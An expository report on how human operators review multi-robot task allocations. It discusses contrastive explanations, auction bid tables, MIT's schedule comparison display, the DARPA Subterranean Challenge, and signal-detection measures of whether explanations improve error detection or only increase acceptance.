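# Explaining multi-robot task allocations to human operators

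## The allocation problem and what it means to explain an allocation

Multi-robot task allocation is the problem of deciding which robot in a team does which task. It arises in warehouses, open-pit mines, search and rescue, and military work with uninhabited vehicles. The decisions are usually made by software, which this report calls the allocator, whatever algorithm it runs. The allocator usually also computes a schedule and routes, because the allocation, schedule and routes depend on each other. For example, a drone that flies to a distant task starts its next one later.

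Human operators routinely review, validate and approve complex allocations before the robots set out, according to *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024). After a flood, for example, an operator might have to judge whether a proposed plan for four drones and seven tasks is a good one.

It is almost impossible for an operator to check an allocation by eye against all the alternatives. If any drone can do any task, there are n^m ways to assign m tasks to n drones, or 16,384 for four drones and seven tasks. If the order in which each drone does its tasks also matters, the count rises to 604,800. Many of these plans are impossible (a drone with no stretcher can't carry a casualty) and many more make little sense, but the operator would still have to see why. When Schneider and colleagues piloted their experiment, they found that four robots and seven tasks already took people significant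 effort, and they stayed at that size.

Operators check an allocation by asking about whatever looks odd, such as why one drone was chosen over a closer one, rather than by going through the alternatives. Researchers have built several kinds of explanation to answer such questions, including tables of the robots' auction bids, screens that show the difference between two plans, and short generated texts. These could help the operator catch a bad allocation, but they could also just make the operator more comfortable approving whatever is on the screen, and the two effects can look very similar to an observer.

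### Two drones and two tasks

In a small example, drones A and B must each take one task, and the allocator minimises total flying time.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 min | 5 min |
| Drone B | 6 min | 12 min |

There are only two plans. Sending A to task 1 and B to task 2 takes 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. Sending A to task 2 and B to task 1 takes 5 + 6 = 11 minutes, so the allocator picks the second plan.

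This allocation looks wrong on the map because B is flying to task 1 even though A is nearer, so the operator asks why A wasn't sent. Swapping the two would add 5 minutes to the total time. A is faster than B at both tasks, but it saves 7 minutes on task 2 and only 2 on task 1, so it is better used on task 2. This explanation is correct and short, and an operator who had looked only at task 1 learns something from it.

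Now suppose that B's 12 minutes include a detour round a no-fly zone that the authorities lifted this morning. The true figure is 6 minutes, but nobody has updated the allocator.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 min | 5 min |
| Drone B | 6 min | 12 min in the system, 6 min in fact |

The swap would now take 4 + 6 = 10 minutes, one minute less than the plan on the screen. But the allocator computes its explanation from the same table as its plan, so an operator who asks "why not A?" is still told that the swap would take 5 minutes longer. Asking again gives the same answer. Only an operator who sees the 12 and also knows about the zone can catch the error.

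The wording of the software's answer therefore matters a good deal. The swap is better whenever B can do task 2 in less than 7 minutes. The software could say "this plan is best as long as B needs more than 7 minutes for task 2", which uses the same arithmetic as "5 minutes more" but shows the doubtful figure to the operator, the only person able to question it.

Whether an allocation is bad also depends on the goal. If the goal were the shortest makespan (the time from the start until the last task is finished), the outdated number would do no harm, because both plans would finish at minute 6 with the true figures. Scoring operators on catching bad allocations therefore requires defining the goal first.

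The outdated 12 is a specification error, a mistake in the allocator's input. In a solver failure, the table is right but the software returns the 16-minute plan, for example because it stopped searching too early. The operator's question can expose a solver failure without any outside knowledge, because forcing the swap and solving again gives an 11-minute alternative, which is visibly shorter than the plan. With a specification error, the same procedure returns the same wrong comparison every time. Schneider and colleagues allow for this by treating a plan as optimal only for the specification that people supplied, which may contain human error, for instance in the robots' speeds or in the network of tasks.

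### Contrastive questions and foils

"Why B and not A?" is a contrastive question, and the alternative the asker has in mind (A doing task 1) is the foil. In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller took the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton and argued to AI researchers that people nearly always explain why one event happened rather than another.

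Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the idea to Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. An operator's question is ambiguous in the same way. "Why is B doing task 1?" might mean why B rather than A, why task 1 rather than task 2, or why now rather than in an hour, and each of these needs its own answer.

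People tend to ask such questions when something surprises them. The foil is then what they expected, and Miller says it gives insight into their mental model. That expectation may be mistaken, or it may point to a bad allocation. An operator might ask "why not A?" because she has overlooked that A is more useful elsewhere, or because she knows the no-fly zone is gone. The software gives the same reply in both cases, but she should accept it only in the first.

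Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, meaning a cause of P with nothing corresponding to it in the history of not-Q. Such explanations are brief because they leave out everything the two cases share. By this standard, "5 minutes more" is rather thin. It gives the difference in the totals but not its cause, which is that B takes 12 minutes on task 2 and A takes 5. In the two-drone case, the fuller explanation also exposes the error, but this is partly luck. If both plans sent a third drone to a task that had already been cancelled, a list of differences would omit the mistake because the plans share it.

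*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, defines this formally. A planner takes a problem Π and returns a plan π, and the user asks "why not π′?". A satisfactory explanation lets the user verify either that the planner could not have produced π′ for this problem or that π′ is no better than π by the chosen criterion. Both tests are relative to Π, so an explanation can meet the definition and still justify a bad plan if Π is wrong. With the outdated 12 in Π, for example, the swap has a cost of 16 against 11 for the original plan, and the explanation meets the definition.

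The operator seldom has a complete π′ to offer. "A should do task 1" specifies only one assignment, so the rest must still be worked out. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this. The user asks a question, and the system turns it into a constraint, adds it to the original problem, and solves the new problem with the same planner. The user compares the resulting foil plan with the original and may ask further questions. With two drones the demand determines the whole allocation, but with four drones and seven tasks, moving one task can change who does the other six, so the problem has to be solved again. The allocation system CMAoE relies on this re-solving.

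This method is limited as a way to find specification errors because Krarup and colleagues only ever tighten the problem. Their user can insist that A take task 1 but cannot delete a no-fly zone, since that would loosen the problem. They also assume that the user and the planner share the same actions, objects and goal, and essentially the same starting state. These assumptions are reasonable for a method that explores preferences, but they leave out much of what goes wrong when somebody enters the wrong speed.

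Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, take the broader view that explaining a plan means reconciling what the person believes about the machine with how it works. The machine can either behave as people expect or change their expectations by communicating. In the no-fly case the operator's expectation is correct, so an explanation that changed it would do harm.

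Miller's survey also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made. It warns that explanations can be used to persuade. If the designer's aim is trust, a convincing answer may matter more than the true cause. "5 minutes more" at least accurately reports what the allocator computed, but the operator cannot tell from the wording whether to be persuaded by it.

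### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans from three planning domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 (89.9%) were contrastive, asking why the plan made a particular decision rather than another. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. Another 35 asked why the plan used one action rather than another at a given point, which is closest to asking "why this drone and not that one". The sample was small and the domains were not specifically about multi-robot allocation, but the participants showed a clear preference for contrastive questions.

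The best source on the questions people ask about robot teams is *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022). They interviewed four experts whose work covered warehouse automation, mining, construction, transportation and computer games, then gave a questionnaire to ten experts. The study was about moving many robots without collisions, so the five kinds of question it found concern routes more than which robot does what.

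| Kind of question | Examples |
|---|---|
| About the plan | Why did these robots take this path when I expected another? Why did this one wait so long? Why is there congestion here? |
| About the measure of quality | Why is this plan sub-optimal? |
| About consistency | Why does this robot always get to go first? |
| About the algorithm | Why does it take so long to find a path on this map? |
| About design | Why do I need this many robots? |

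The consistency questions are easy to overlook but could be valuable for catching errors. Someone who approves one plan at a time is unlikely to notice that a mistyped speed keeps one drone idle, though the pattern might stand out over twenty plans.

Brandao and colleagues also sorted the answers by what they refer to. Some refer to the plan itself ("because that would delay other robots"). Others refer to the problem, such as priorities, obstacles or the measure of quality, and this category would include specification errors. Some refer to the algorithm, for example that it is sub-optimal or has a bug, and these cover solver failures. A few refer to execution, as when a robot has broken down or moves slower than expected. The experts stressed that most real-world systems run fast algorithms that can miss the best plan, so "the planner is sub-optimal" will often be the honest answer, though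 vendors will probably be reluctant to display it.

The questionnaire included sample explanations from three simple prototypes. The first forced the path the user expected, solved again and reported whether the cost was higher or the same. The second searched for the lowest priority weight that would make the expected path optimal, much like the 7-minute threshold in the drone example. The third searched for a change to the map that would make it optimal. Respondents complained that the explanations focused on a single robot and left out how the change would affect the others. Several wanted explanations to follow the chain of events, such as robot 1 waiting and making robot 2 late, which then delays robot 3.

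Participants in this study admitted that, even as experts, they sometimes lack "good intuition for what a good solution looks like" in large problems. This limits how well contrastive explanations can help them detect bad allocations, because a contrastive question starts from an expectation. If a bad allocation looks ordinary, operators won't ask about it or see an explanation, however good that explanation would have been.

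Brandao and colleagues spoke to people who build and tune these systems, not to operators who approve plans under time pressure, and they leave site engineers and other end users to future work. Their lists show the range of questions but give little indication of how common each one is. They also did not test whether any of the explanations led to better decisions.

### Measuring detection apart from acceptance

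To test that, a researcher has to show people both good and bad allocations, because a study with only good ones can measure only willingness to accept. The researcher then counts four outcomes: accepting a good allocation (proper use), rejecting a good one (disuse), accepting a bad one (overreliance, which some of the literature calls misuse), and rejecting a bad one (correct rejection, the measure closest to detection).

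Take an invented count. A person judges 100 allocations, of which 20 are bad, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good allocations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 77 |
| Good allocations rejected | 8 | 3 |
| Bad allocations rejected (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Bad allocations accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Right decisions in all | 82 | 83 |
| Correct rejection rate | 50% | 30% |

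Accuracy rises by one percentage point, while detection of bad allocations falls from 50% to 30%. Reporting only accuracy would make this look like a small success. The rise in accuracy also depends heavily on bad allocations being rare. If half of the 100 allocations were bad and the person's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, accuracy would instead drop from 70% to about 63%.

Signal detection theory separates the two things going on. Let H be the share of good allocations that the person accepts and F the share of bad ones that the person accepts. Let z turn a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

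- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the person tells good from bad. Bias measures the person's overall tendency to accept or reject, with negative values meaning a tendency to accept. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on choosing uninhabited vehicles, applies both measures to automated advice. It also corrects for people who accept everything or nothing, since z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1.

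In the invented count, d′ barely changes, from 1.28 without explanations to 1.26 with them, while bias moves from −0.64 to −1.15. The person is no better at telling good allocations from bad, but says yes more often.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something close to this pattern in real data. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, and it was 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had a threshold close to that of people without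 AI. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not change their threshold.

Word puzzles are very different from drone tasks, and c in this experiment measures readiness to say "present" rather than readiness to approve a plan. The experiment is still a very clean demonstration that explanations can shift the threshold without changing accuracy.

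A lean towards accepting can be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in the same terms. In its model, a lean towards accepting the AI's advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, and a neutral stance is best when the two are about equally accurate. Whether the lean helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the invented count, the person wrongly rejects five fewer good allocations but accepts four more bad ones. That is a net benefit only if flying a bad plan does less than 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and in a rescue it could easily do far more.

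Confidence needs its own measure. An experiment can ask people how sure they are after every decision, then average the ratings for right and wrong decisions separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone averages 75 out of 100 when right and 60 when wrong, and that with explanations the averages become 90 and 88. Mean confidence has risen, but the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 2, so feeling unsure now hardly helps the person tell which decisions to check again. A general trust questionnaire at the end of a session cannot detect this change. The "confidence" in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cannot detect it either, because it is the machine's stated confidence in its own advice. The most informative figure would be how sure people are when they accept a bad allocation, though an experiment needs a fair number of bad allocations before that average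 means much.

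## Bid tables from robot auctions

Some allocators hold an auction among the robots, and for these a bid table is the easiest explanation to produce. The auction already collects the robots' bids, so when an operator asks "why A and not B?" the software can show both bids. This answer is faithful because the same comparison decided which robot got the task. However, it explains only one award, and the operator has to approve a whole plan.

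### How robots bid

*The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch* (Schneider, Poulton and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual auction sequence. An auctioneer program announces a task, each robot computes and sends a bid, and the auctioneer awards the task to the lowest bidder if bids are costs or the highest if they are values. Each robot only has to plan for itself, so the auctioneer needs very little information about the team. Most auctions produce a good allocation, not necessarily the best, because finding the best one can take too much computing.

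A bid can combine several factors:

bid = w₀f₀ + w₁f₁ + …

Each f is a factor, such as the distance to the task or the task's priority, and each w sets how much that factor counts. The ambulance study used only one factor, estimated travel time, and let simulated ambulances bid for real emergency calls from London's 2016 records. The auction's choices gave significantly shorter predicted response times than the dispatchers' choices.

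A robot that already has work can also bid the extra time a new task would add to its current route. Suppose drone C is flying to one house, and a second house lies 3 minutes beyond it. C bids only 3 minutes for the second house, even though that house is 10 minutes from C's base. Drone D, which is 5 minutes from the second house, bids 5 and loses.

A central auctioneer is a weak point where radio contact is poor. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, does not use one. Each robot builds a bundle, an ordered list of the tasks it intends to do, adding tasks according to how much they improve its own plan. The robots then exchange bids. If two robots have claimed the same task, both apply the same rule, under which the robot with the worse bid gives up the task. The robots repeat these steps until their claims agree.

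Losing one task can invalidate a robot's bids on others in its bundle. If another drone outbids C for the first house, C's bid of 3 for the second no longer holds, because it depended on C passing nearby. C then has to give up the second house too and bid again.

### The two drones in an auction

Drones A and B can each take one task, with the times from the original two-drone table. The auctioneer announces task 1 first. A bids 4 minutes and B bids 6, so A wins. That leaves task 2 to B, which needs 12 minutes for it. The total is 16 minutes, whereas giving task 1 to B and task 2 to A would take 11.

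An operator who asks why A won the task is correctly told that A bid 4 and B bid 6. The operator may never ask, because A is nearer on the map and the award looks right. But the two bids don't show that the plan is 5 minutes longer than necessary. To see that, the operator would also need to know that A would have bid 5 on task 2 if A had still been free.

The total depends on the order in which the tasks are announced. If the auctioneer starts with task 2, A wins it with 5, B takes task 1 with 6, and the total is 11. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (Clinch, Wood and Manzie, 2023) analyses a version in which all unassigned tasks are open in every round and the lowest bid on any of them wins. Order then doesn't matter, but the lowest of the four bids is still A's 4 for task 1, so the total is 16 again. The consensus-based bundle algorithm also gives 16. Both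 drones prefer task 1 and claim it, but B gives way because its 6 is worse than A's 4, and ends up with task 2.

The loss can be much larger than 5 minutes. If B needed 100 minutes for task 2, the auction would return a 104-minute plan even though an 11-minute plan was available, and the bids for task 1 would still be 4 and 6. Clinch and colleagues prove that their method's total is never more than twice the best total, but only when the quantity being minimized behaves like ordinary distance and is the same for all robots. Their robots can also take several tasks each, so the guarantee does not cover the two drones.

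An allocator can also use the same bids to find the assignment with the lowest total cost. Dahlquist, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) do this in *Reactive Multi-agent Coordination using Auction-based Task Allocation and Behavior Trees*, after collecting every robot's cost for every available task. This finds the 11-minute plan, but the bid table now makes a good plan look like a mistake, because task 1 goes to B, which bid 6, even though A bid 4.

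Another option is to change what a bid measures. Ito and Kamimura (2026), in *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering*, compute robot i's bid for task j from its distances d to all the tasks:

b(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)) / Σₗ exp(−d(i, l))

Each robot's bids add up to 1, so a high bid means the task is much closer to the robot than the other tasks are. Using minutes instead of distances, A bids 0.73 on task 1 and 0.27 on task 2, while B bids 0.998 and 0.002. The highest bid wins, so B takes task 1 and A takes task 2. The formula works well in this example because B's bid on task 1 reflects how bad task 2 would be for it, but the formula doesn't guarantee the best plan in general.

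| How the software uses the bids | Bids for task 1 | Who gets task 1 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost wins | A 4, B 6 | A | 16 min |
| Lowest total over all bids | A 4, B 6 | B | 11 min |
| Highest relative bid wins | A 0.73, B 0.998 | B | 11 min |

An operator who trusts a plan only when the lowest bidder wins would accept the 16-minute plan and reject a better one based on the same four bids. Showing all the bids, including A's 5 for task 2, would let the operator find the better plan by adding them up. But four drones and seven tasks already produce 28 bids, and if each drone bids how much each task adds to its route, the bids change after every award.

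### What shows up in the table

Bid tables are better at exposing problems with individual robots. In the no-fly example, a bid table would put B's outdated 12 minutes for task 2 on the screen, where an operator who knows that the zone has gone could question it. (By luck, the auction's plan is also the better one with the true figures.)

Strange-looking values are sometimes deliberate, however. In Dahlquist and colleagues' system, a robot's cost for its current delivery drops to zero once it has picked up the object, which stops the allocator from giving it a different task. An operator who didn't know this would see a robot apparently bidding zero to cross the building.

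An operator can also spot a problem when a robot is missing from the bid table. The nearest drone, for example, may be absent because it has lost radio contact, and the operator may know that it is otherwise working normally. London's ambulance service had a related failure in 1992, though its software did not use an auction. According to the ambulance study by Schneider and colleagues, the system lost track of vehicles within hours of its launch, then sent several ambulances to some calls and none to others. If the system had listed the candidates for each call, at least the dispatchers who knew which ambulances to expect could have noticed that some were missing.

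The table can also show a near tie, where a small error in a travel time would change the winner. However, the gap between the top two bids can overstate how much a cost can change without affecting the result. Clinch and colleagues calculate how far each cost can move before their auction gives a different result. In the two-drone example, A's bid of 4 for task 1 beats B's 6 by 2 minutes, but the result changes as soon as A's cost for task 1 rises above 5, because A would then win task 2 before task 1 was settled. A table for task 1 leaves out the closest competing bid, which is A's own bid for task 2.

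Earlier awards are just as hard to see. The table for the second house shows C at 3 and D at 5, but not that C's bid depends on C visiting the first house. A table can also go out of date while the operator is reading it. Dahlquist and colleagues rerun their auction at a fixed rate, and *Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025) describes a system for mines that redistributes tasks as conditions change and as a remote operator adds new ones. Ito and Kamimura's method has no single shared table, because each robot runs the auction alone, using its own estimates of where the others are.

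Comparing bids also can't reveal an error that all the bidders share. If nobody has told the allocator that a task was cancelled, the robots' bids for it will still look consistent. If every travel time is 20% too long, the same robot wins and the error does little harm, but a wrong priority or an error on one stretch of the map can lead to a bad plan.

### A bidding system underground

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge to test robots in tunnels, caves and an unfinished nuclear power plant. A single operator supervised each team's robots as they looked for objects such as backpacks and mannequins standing in for survivors. CSIRO Data61, a team from Australia's national science agency, the company Emesent and Georgia Tech, used an auction to divide the work. At the final event in September 2021, it tied for first place with 23 points. *Team CERBERUS Wins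 the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that it lost the tiebreak because it scored its last point later than the winner did, with under 30 seconds left.

*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team came to rely on bidding. In 2019 its operators mostly set waypoints by hand. At the power plant in February 2020, the robots explored on their own but tended to bunch together, so the team adopted task allocation, which accounted for most missions in its cave trials that September.

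The auction adapted the consensus protocol of Choi and colleagues to a changing set of tasks. Each task's reward shrank with the time a robot would need to complete it. A robot bid the amount a new task would add to the total reward of its bundle of tasks, and the highest bid won. When robots lost contact, separate groups could keep allocating tasks. If robots in different groups claimed the same task, the lower bidder dropped it once they were back in contact.

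The team found rewards hard to tune, so it added priority levels. A higher priority counted as an infinitely higher reward, so a high-priority task always came before an ordinary one. In the caves, the software gave each unexplored opening one of three priorities based on its size, so the robots followed the main passages before exploring smaller openings.

Operators steered the auction mainly through these priorities. They could draw a region on the map to attract robots to a promising area or keep them away from a dangerous one, and could apply the region to particular robots or kinds of task. Hudson and colleagues call this tool powerful but difficult to use. *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* (Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) describes a later interface in which the operator could also right-click a task to cancel it or assign it to a chosen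 robot. Tasks the operator created had higher priority by default.

The interface showed tasks as pins on a 3D map, green for those under way and red for those without a robot. Blue lines joined each robot to the tasks in its bundle in the order it would do them. Left-clicking a pin showed details including the assigned robot, its bid value and the task's priority.

A winning bid doesn't explain why A wasn't chosen unless A's bid is shown next to it. Bids were also hard to interpret because, according to Chen and colleagues, they took account of execution cost, time-discounted reward and past failures. A low bid could mean that the robot was far away or that it had already failed at the task, and the operator would respond differently to each. An operator with other work also has little time to click through bids. At the power plant, one of the robots' object detectors sent 13.3 reports a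 minute in the first run, which overwhelmed the operator until the team raised the detection thresholds.

Hudson and colleagues report that in the cave trials, the navigation software penalized difficult terrain too little, so the robots often chose short routes over ground they could have avoided. Every ground robot used the same software, so comparing their bids would not have revealed the problem.

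### What the operators noticed

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested the Data61 system with two of its expert operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs. The test consisted of twelve 30-minute searches for 16 hidden objects on an outdoor course, usually with three robots. In half the runs the operator could intervene freely, and in the other half could only confirm the objects that the robots found.

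The teams found 90 of 96 objects with intervention and 81 without it. Most of the difference came from one pair of runs on the same course, where a narrow gap held the robots back and an operator could get them past it. In that pair, the robots found 14 objects with intervention and 7 without it.

After watching the autonomous runs, the operators said they trusted the robots more and were less likely to intervene in future. One said it was best to "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". Their trust grew even though they said they could not always understand the robots' behaviour. Some of that trust was probably deserved. The robots found all 16 objects in one autonomous run, and on an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the software had taken over and rolled the robots.

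This experiment varied whether operators could intervene. It did not compare operators who saw bids with operators who didn't, or measure how many deliberately bad allocations operators rejected. It therefore can't show whether bid values helped operators detect errors or contributed to their growing trust.

The operators did notice some bad decisions, apparently from watching where the robots went. In one run, a robot got through a narrow gap and then stopped because the software had created no further task there. In another, a robot searched small corners while a large part of the course remained unexplored, and the operator thought the other robots had already taken the main openings. A bid table would not have helped with the robot that stopped, since robots can't bid on a task the software never created.

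## The MIT schedule comparison display

About ten years before Data61 sent its robots underground, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a single operator supervise the same consensus auction. Their screen showed the results of the bidding instead of the bids. It compared the current schedule with a proposed one, and an operator who thought a task was missing could ask the planner to fit it in.

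### Tasks without drivers

Cummings, How and colleagues describe the simulation, called OPS-USERS, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. The operator supervises two surveillance drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. These vehicles search for hidden, moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. Only the operator can identify a target or approve a missile launch. The operator can also create tasks to search places that seem promising.

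The vehicles run the auction among themselves, which takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. Clare explains in his master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), that when the operator accepts a schedule, the planner sends the vehicles only a prioritized list of tasks. The vehicles then divide the tasks among themselves and can swap them later without the operator's approval.

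An operator of this system therefore can't ask "why this drone and not that one?", because she doesn't approve the choice of drone. She can only ask why a task is in the schedule or out of it. This question is narrower than the one operators usually have about an allocation, but more is often at stake, because choosing the wrong drone delays a search, whereas leaving the search out of the schedule means it doesn't happen.

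### The three shapes

The operator spends most of a mission looking at a map. Meanwhile, the planner keeps computing new schedules. When one scores at least 5% better than the current schedule, a "replan" button flashes green and an alert sounds. The operator can press the button at any time to open the schedule comparison tool.

The tool shows three shapes side by side. The grey one on the left stands for the current schedule and the green one on the right for the planner's latest proposal. The blue one in the middle is the working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal and changes as the operator edits it. In each shape, a grid shows how much of the map the vehicles would search, and a "priority ladder" shows the percentages of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. The screen also shows the tasks the vehicles can't fit in.

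To ask for one of those tasks, the operator drags it into a large triangle in the centre of the screen. The planner then looks for a new schedule that includes it. If the planner finds one, the blue shape changes to match. The operator can repeat this with other tasks, then accept the blue schedule or cancel and keep the grey one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are eleven tasks and the operator drags in a medium-priority one.

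| Tasks included | Current (grey) | Proposed (green) | Working (blue), after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (of 4) | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Medium priority (of 5) | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Low priority (of 2) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The planner can include the task only by dropping a high-priority one. An operator can judge that exchange without knowing anything about auctions. She may know a reason to accept it, for example that the high-priority target has already left the area.

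However, the ladders don't identify the task that was dropped, so she has to look for it among the unassigned ones. Some exchanges don't show up on the ladders at all. If the planner had made room by dropping another medium-priority task, the blue ladder would look exactly like the green one.

### A foil before the word

Clare calls the dragging a "what-if" query, and it works much like the re-solving method Krarup and colleagues published in 2021. The foil is a schedule that includes the missing task. Clare places the query in an older line of research on mixed-initiative scheduling, in which a person and a program build a schedule together.

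The display shows the operator the effects of changing the schedule, but not the reasons for the original schedule. In a later experiment, one participant complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed to be idle. There could have been a good reason. The idle vehicle might have been a boat when the task was on land, or it might have been about to refuel. Dragging the task into the schedule would have shown the participant whether the planner could include it and how much worse the schedule would become. If the planner couldn't include it, the display wouldn't have explained why.

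### Earlier displays for four drones

Earlier MIT research had already found that people can overuse a tool for improving schedules. *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes an earlier simulation in which an operator supervised four drones that had to hit targets within set time windows. One version of the timeline highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended requesting a delay. In missions that needed a lot of replanning, people with this version performed worse than people with plainer timelines or more automation. They kept requesting delays to perfect the future schedule and neglected their immediate targets.

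Brzezinski and Cummings then designed StarVis, a display that previewed the effects of a delay. Each drone was represented by a rectangle, and triangles appeared on it when the drone's schedule had problems. Triangles on the left meant late arrivals, and triangles on the right meant clashes with other drones' targets. Their position also showed the priority of the targets, and taller triangles meant more targets. A "local" version previewed a change only for the drone it mainly affected, but let the operator compare the options directly. A "global" version combined several changes and showed their effects on all four drones.

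People with the local version performed better and were more aware of the situation than people with the global version or no StarVis, without a significant increase in workload. People with the global version did no better than people without StarVis. Brzezinski and Cummings attributed this to the global version showing more information than operators could process in time.

This fits poorly with the complaint, from experts whom Brandao and colleagues consulted, that explanations left out the effects on other robots. However, those experts were judging sample explanations in a questionnaire and did not have to fire missiles. The schedule comparison tool avoids some of the difficulty by reducing the whole team's schedule to a map grid and three percentages, but it hides which tasks changed.

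### What consensus meant

In the first experiment on consensus, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often to interrupt the operator, with prompts to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds (*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*). Rapid replanning could cause high workload, which led to poorer performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also did worse. Those who went along with the prompts, called "Consenters", performed significantly better and had a lower workload.

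In this study, "consensus" meant agreement about when to consider a new schedule, not agreement that the schedule was good. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, a follow-up by Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), makes this distinction explicit. It defines replanning as choosing to compare the new schedule with the current one, whether or not the operator accepts it, so an operator could replan at every prompt and still cancel every time.

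The consensus study also found that people with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner, so some of the Consenters' advantage may have come from skill with this kind of screen. The result gives little basis for predicting what a Consenter would do with a schedule based on a wrong speed or an outdated priority.

About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. One wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". This participant may have misunderstood the planner or correctly described a specification error, but the operators couldn't change the planner's goals to find out which.

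### Changing the prompts

In the follow-up, 29 people had a dial that could set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn them off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. Those who started at 30 or 45 seconds tended to lengthen the interval, while those who started at 120 tended to shorten it.

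People found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in missions that started with prompts every 30 seconds. This is a little strange, because the starting interval had no significant effect on how often, on average, they opened the comparison. The interruptions may have hurt performance, or what people did when they opened the screen may have hurt it, and the published averages can't separate the two.

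People did measurably worse with the shortest interval but felt no less confident. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 3.00 on average after missions that started with an interval of 30 or 45 seconds, and at 2.97 after those that started with 120 seconds.

### Changing the goals

The opposite happened when operators could change the planner's goals. In the original system, these were fixed. The planner was designed to assign as many tasks as possible, weighted by priority, without wasting time on switching between vehicles. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues added five goals that the operator could turn on and off: covering area, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A selected goal had a weight of 1 in the planner's score and an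 unselected one 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unselected.

The experiment had 30 participants, almost all without military experience, in three groups. One group had the original fixed goals, another could select one goal at a time, and the third could select any combination. All three groups used the schedule comparison tool. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

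| | Fixed goals | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission performance | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average changes to the goals per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Self-rated confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| People who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The people who could combine goals were significantly more confident than either of the other groups and rated their own performance higher, but they didn't search more area, find more targets or destroy more hostile ones. They did answer questions about the mission more accurately than the single-goal group, and at some points they responded to messages faster than the people with fixed goals. Some of their extra confidence may have been justified because they knew more about what was going on, but a single rating after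 each mission isn't enough to tell.

The three people who broke the rules destroyed a target during the first ten minutes of one mission, when their orders forbade attacks. The planner would schedule an attack only if the operator had selected that goal, and the operator had to approve every launch, but neither check prevented the attacks. All three people were in the group that could select only one goal at a time. Clare and colleagues suspect that constantly switching between goals raised the chance of error, though they can't rule out inexperience or poor training. Three people is a small sample, but the case at least shows that an operator can approve an action without noticing that it is forbidden.

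### Were there any bad schedules to catch?

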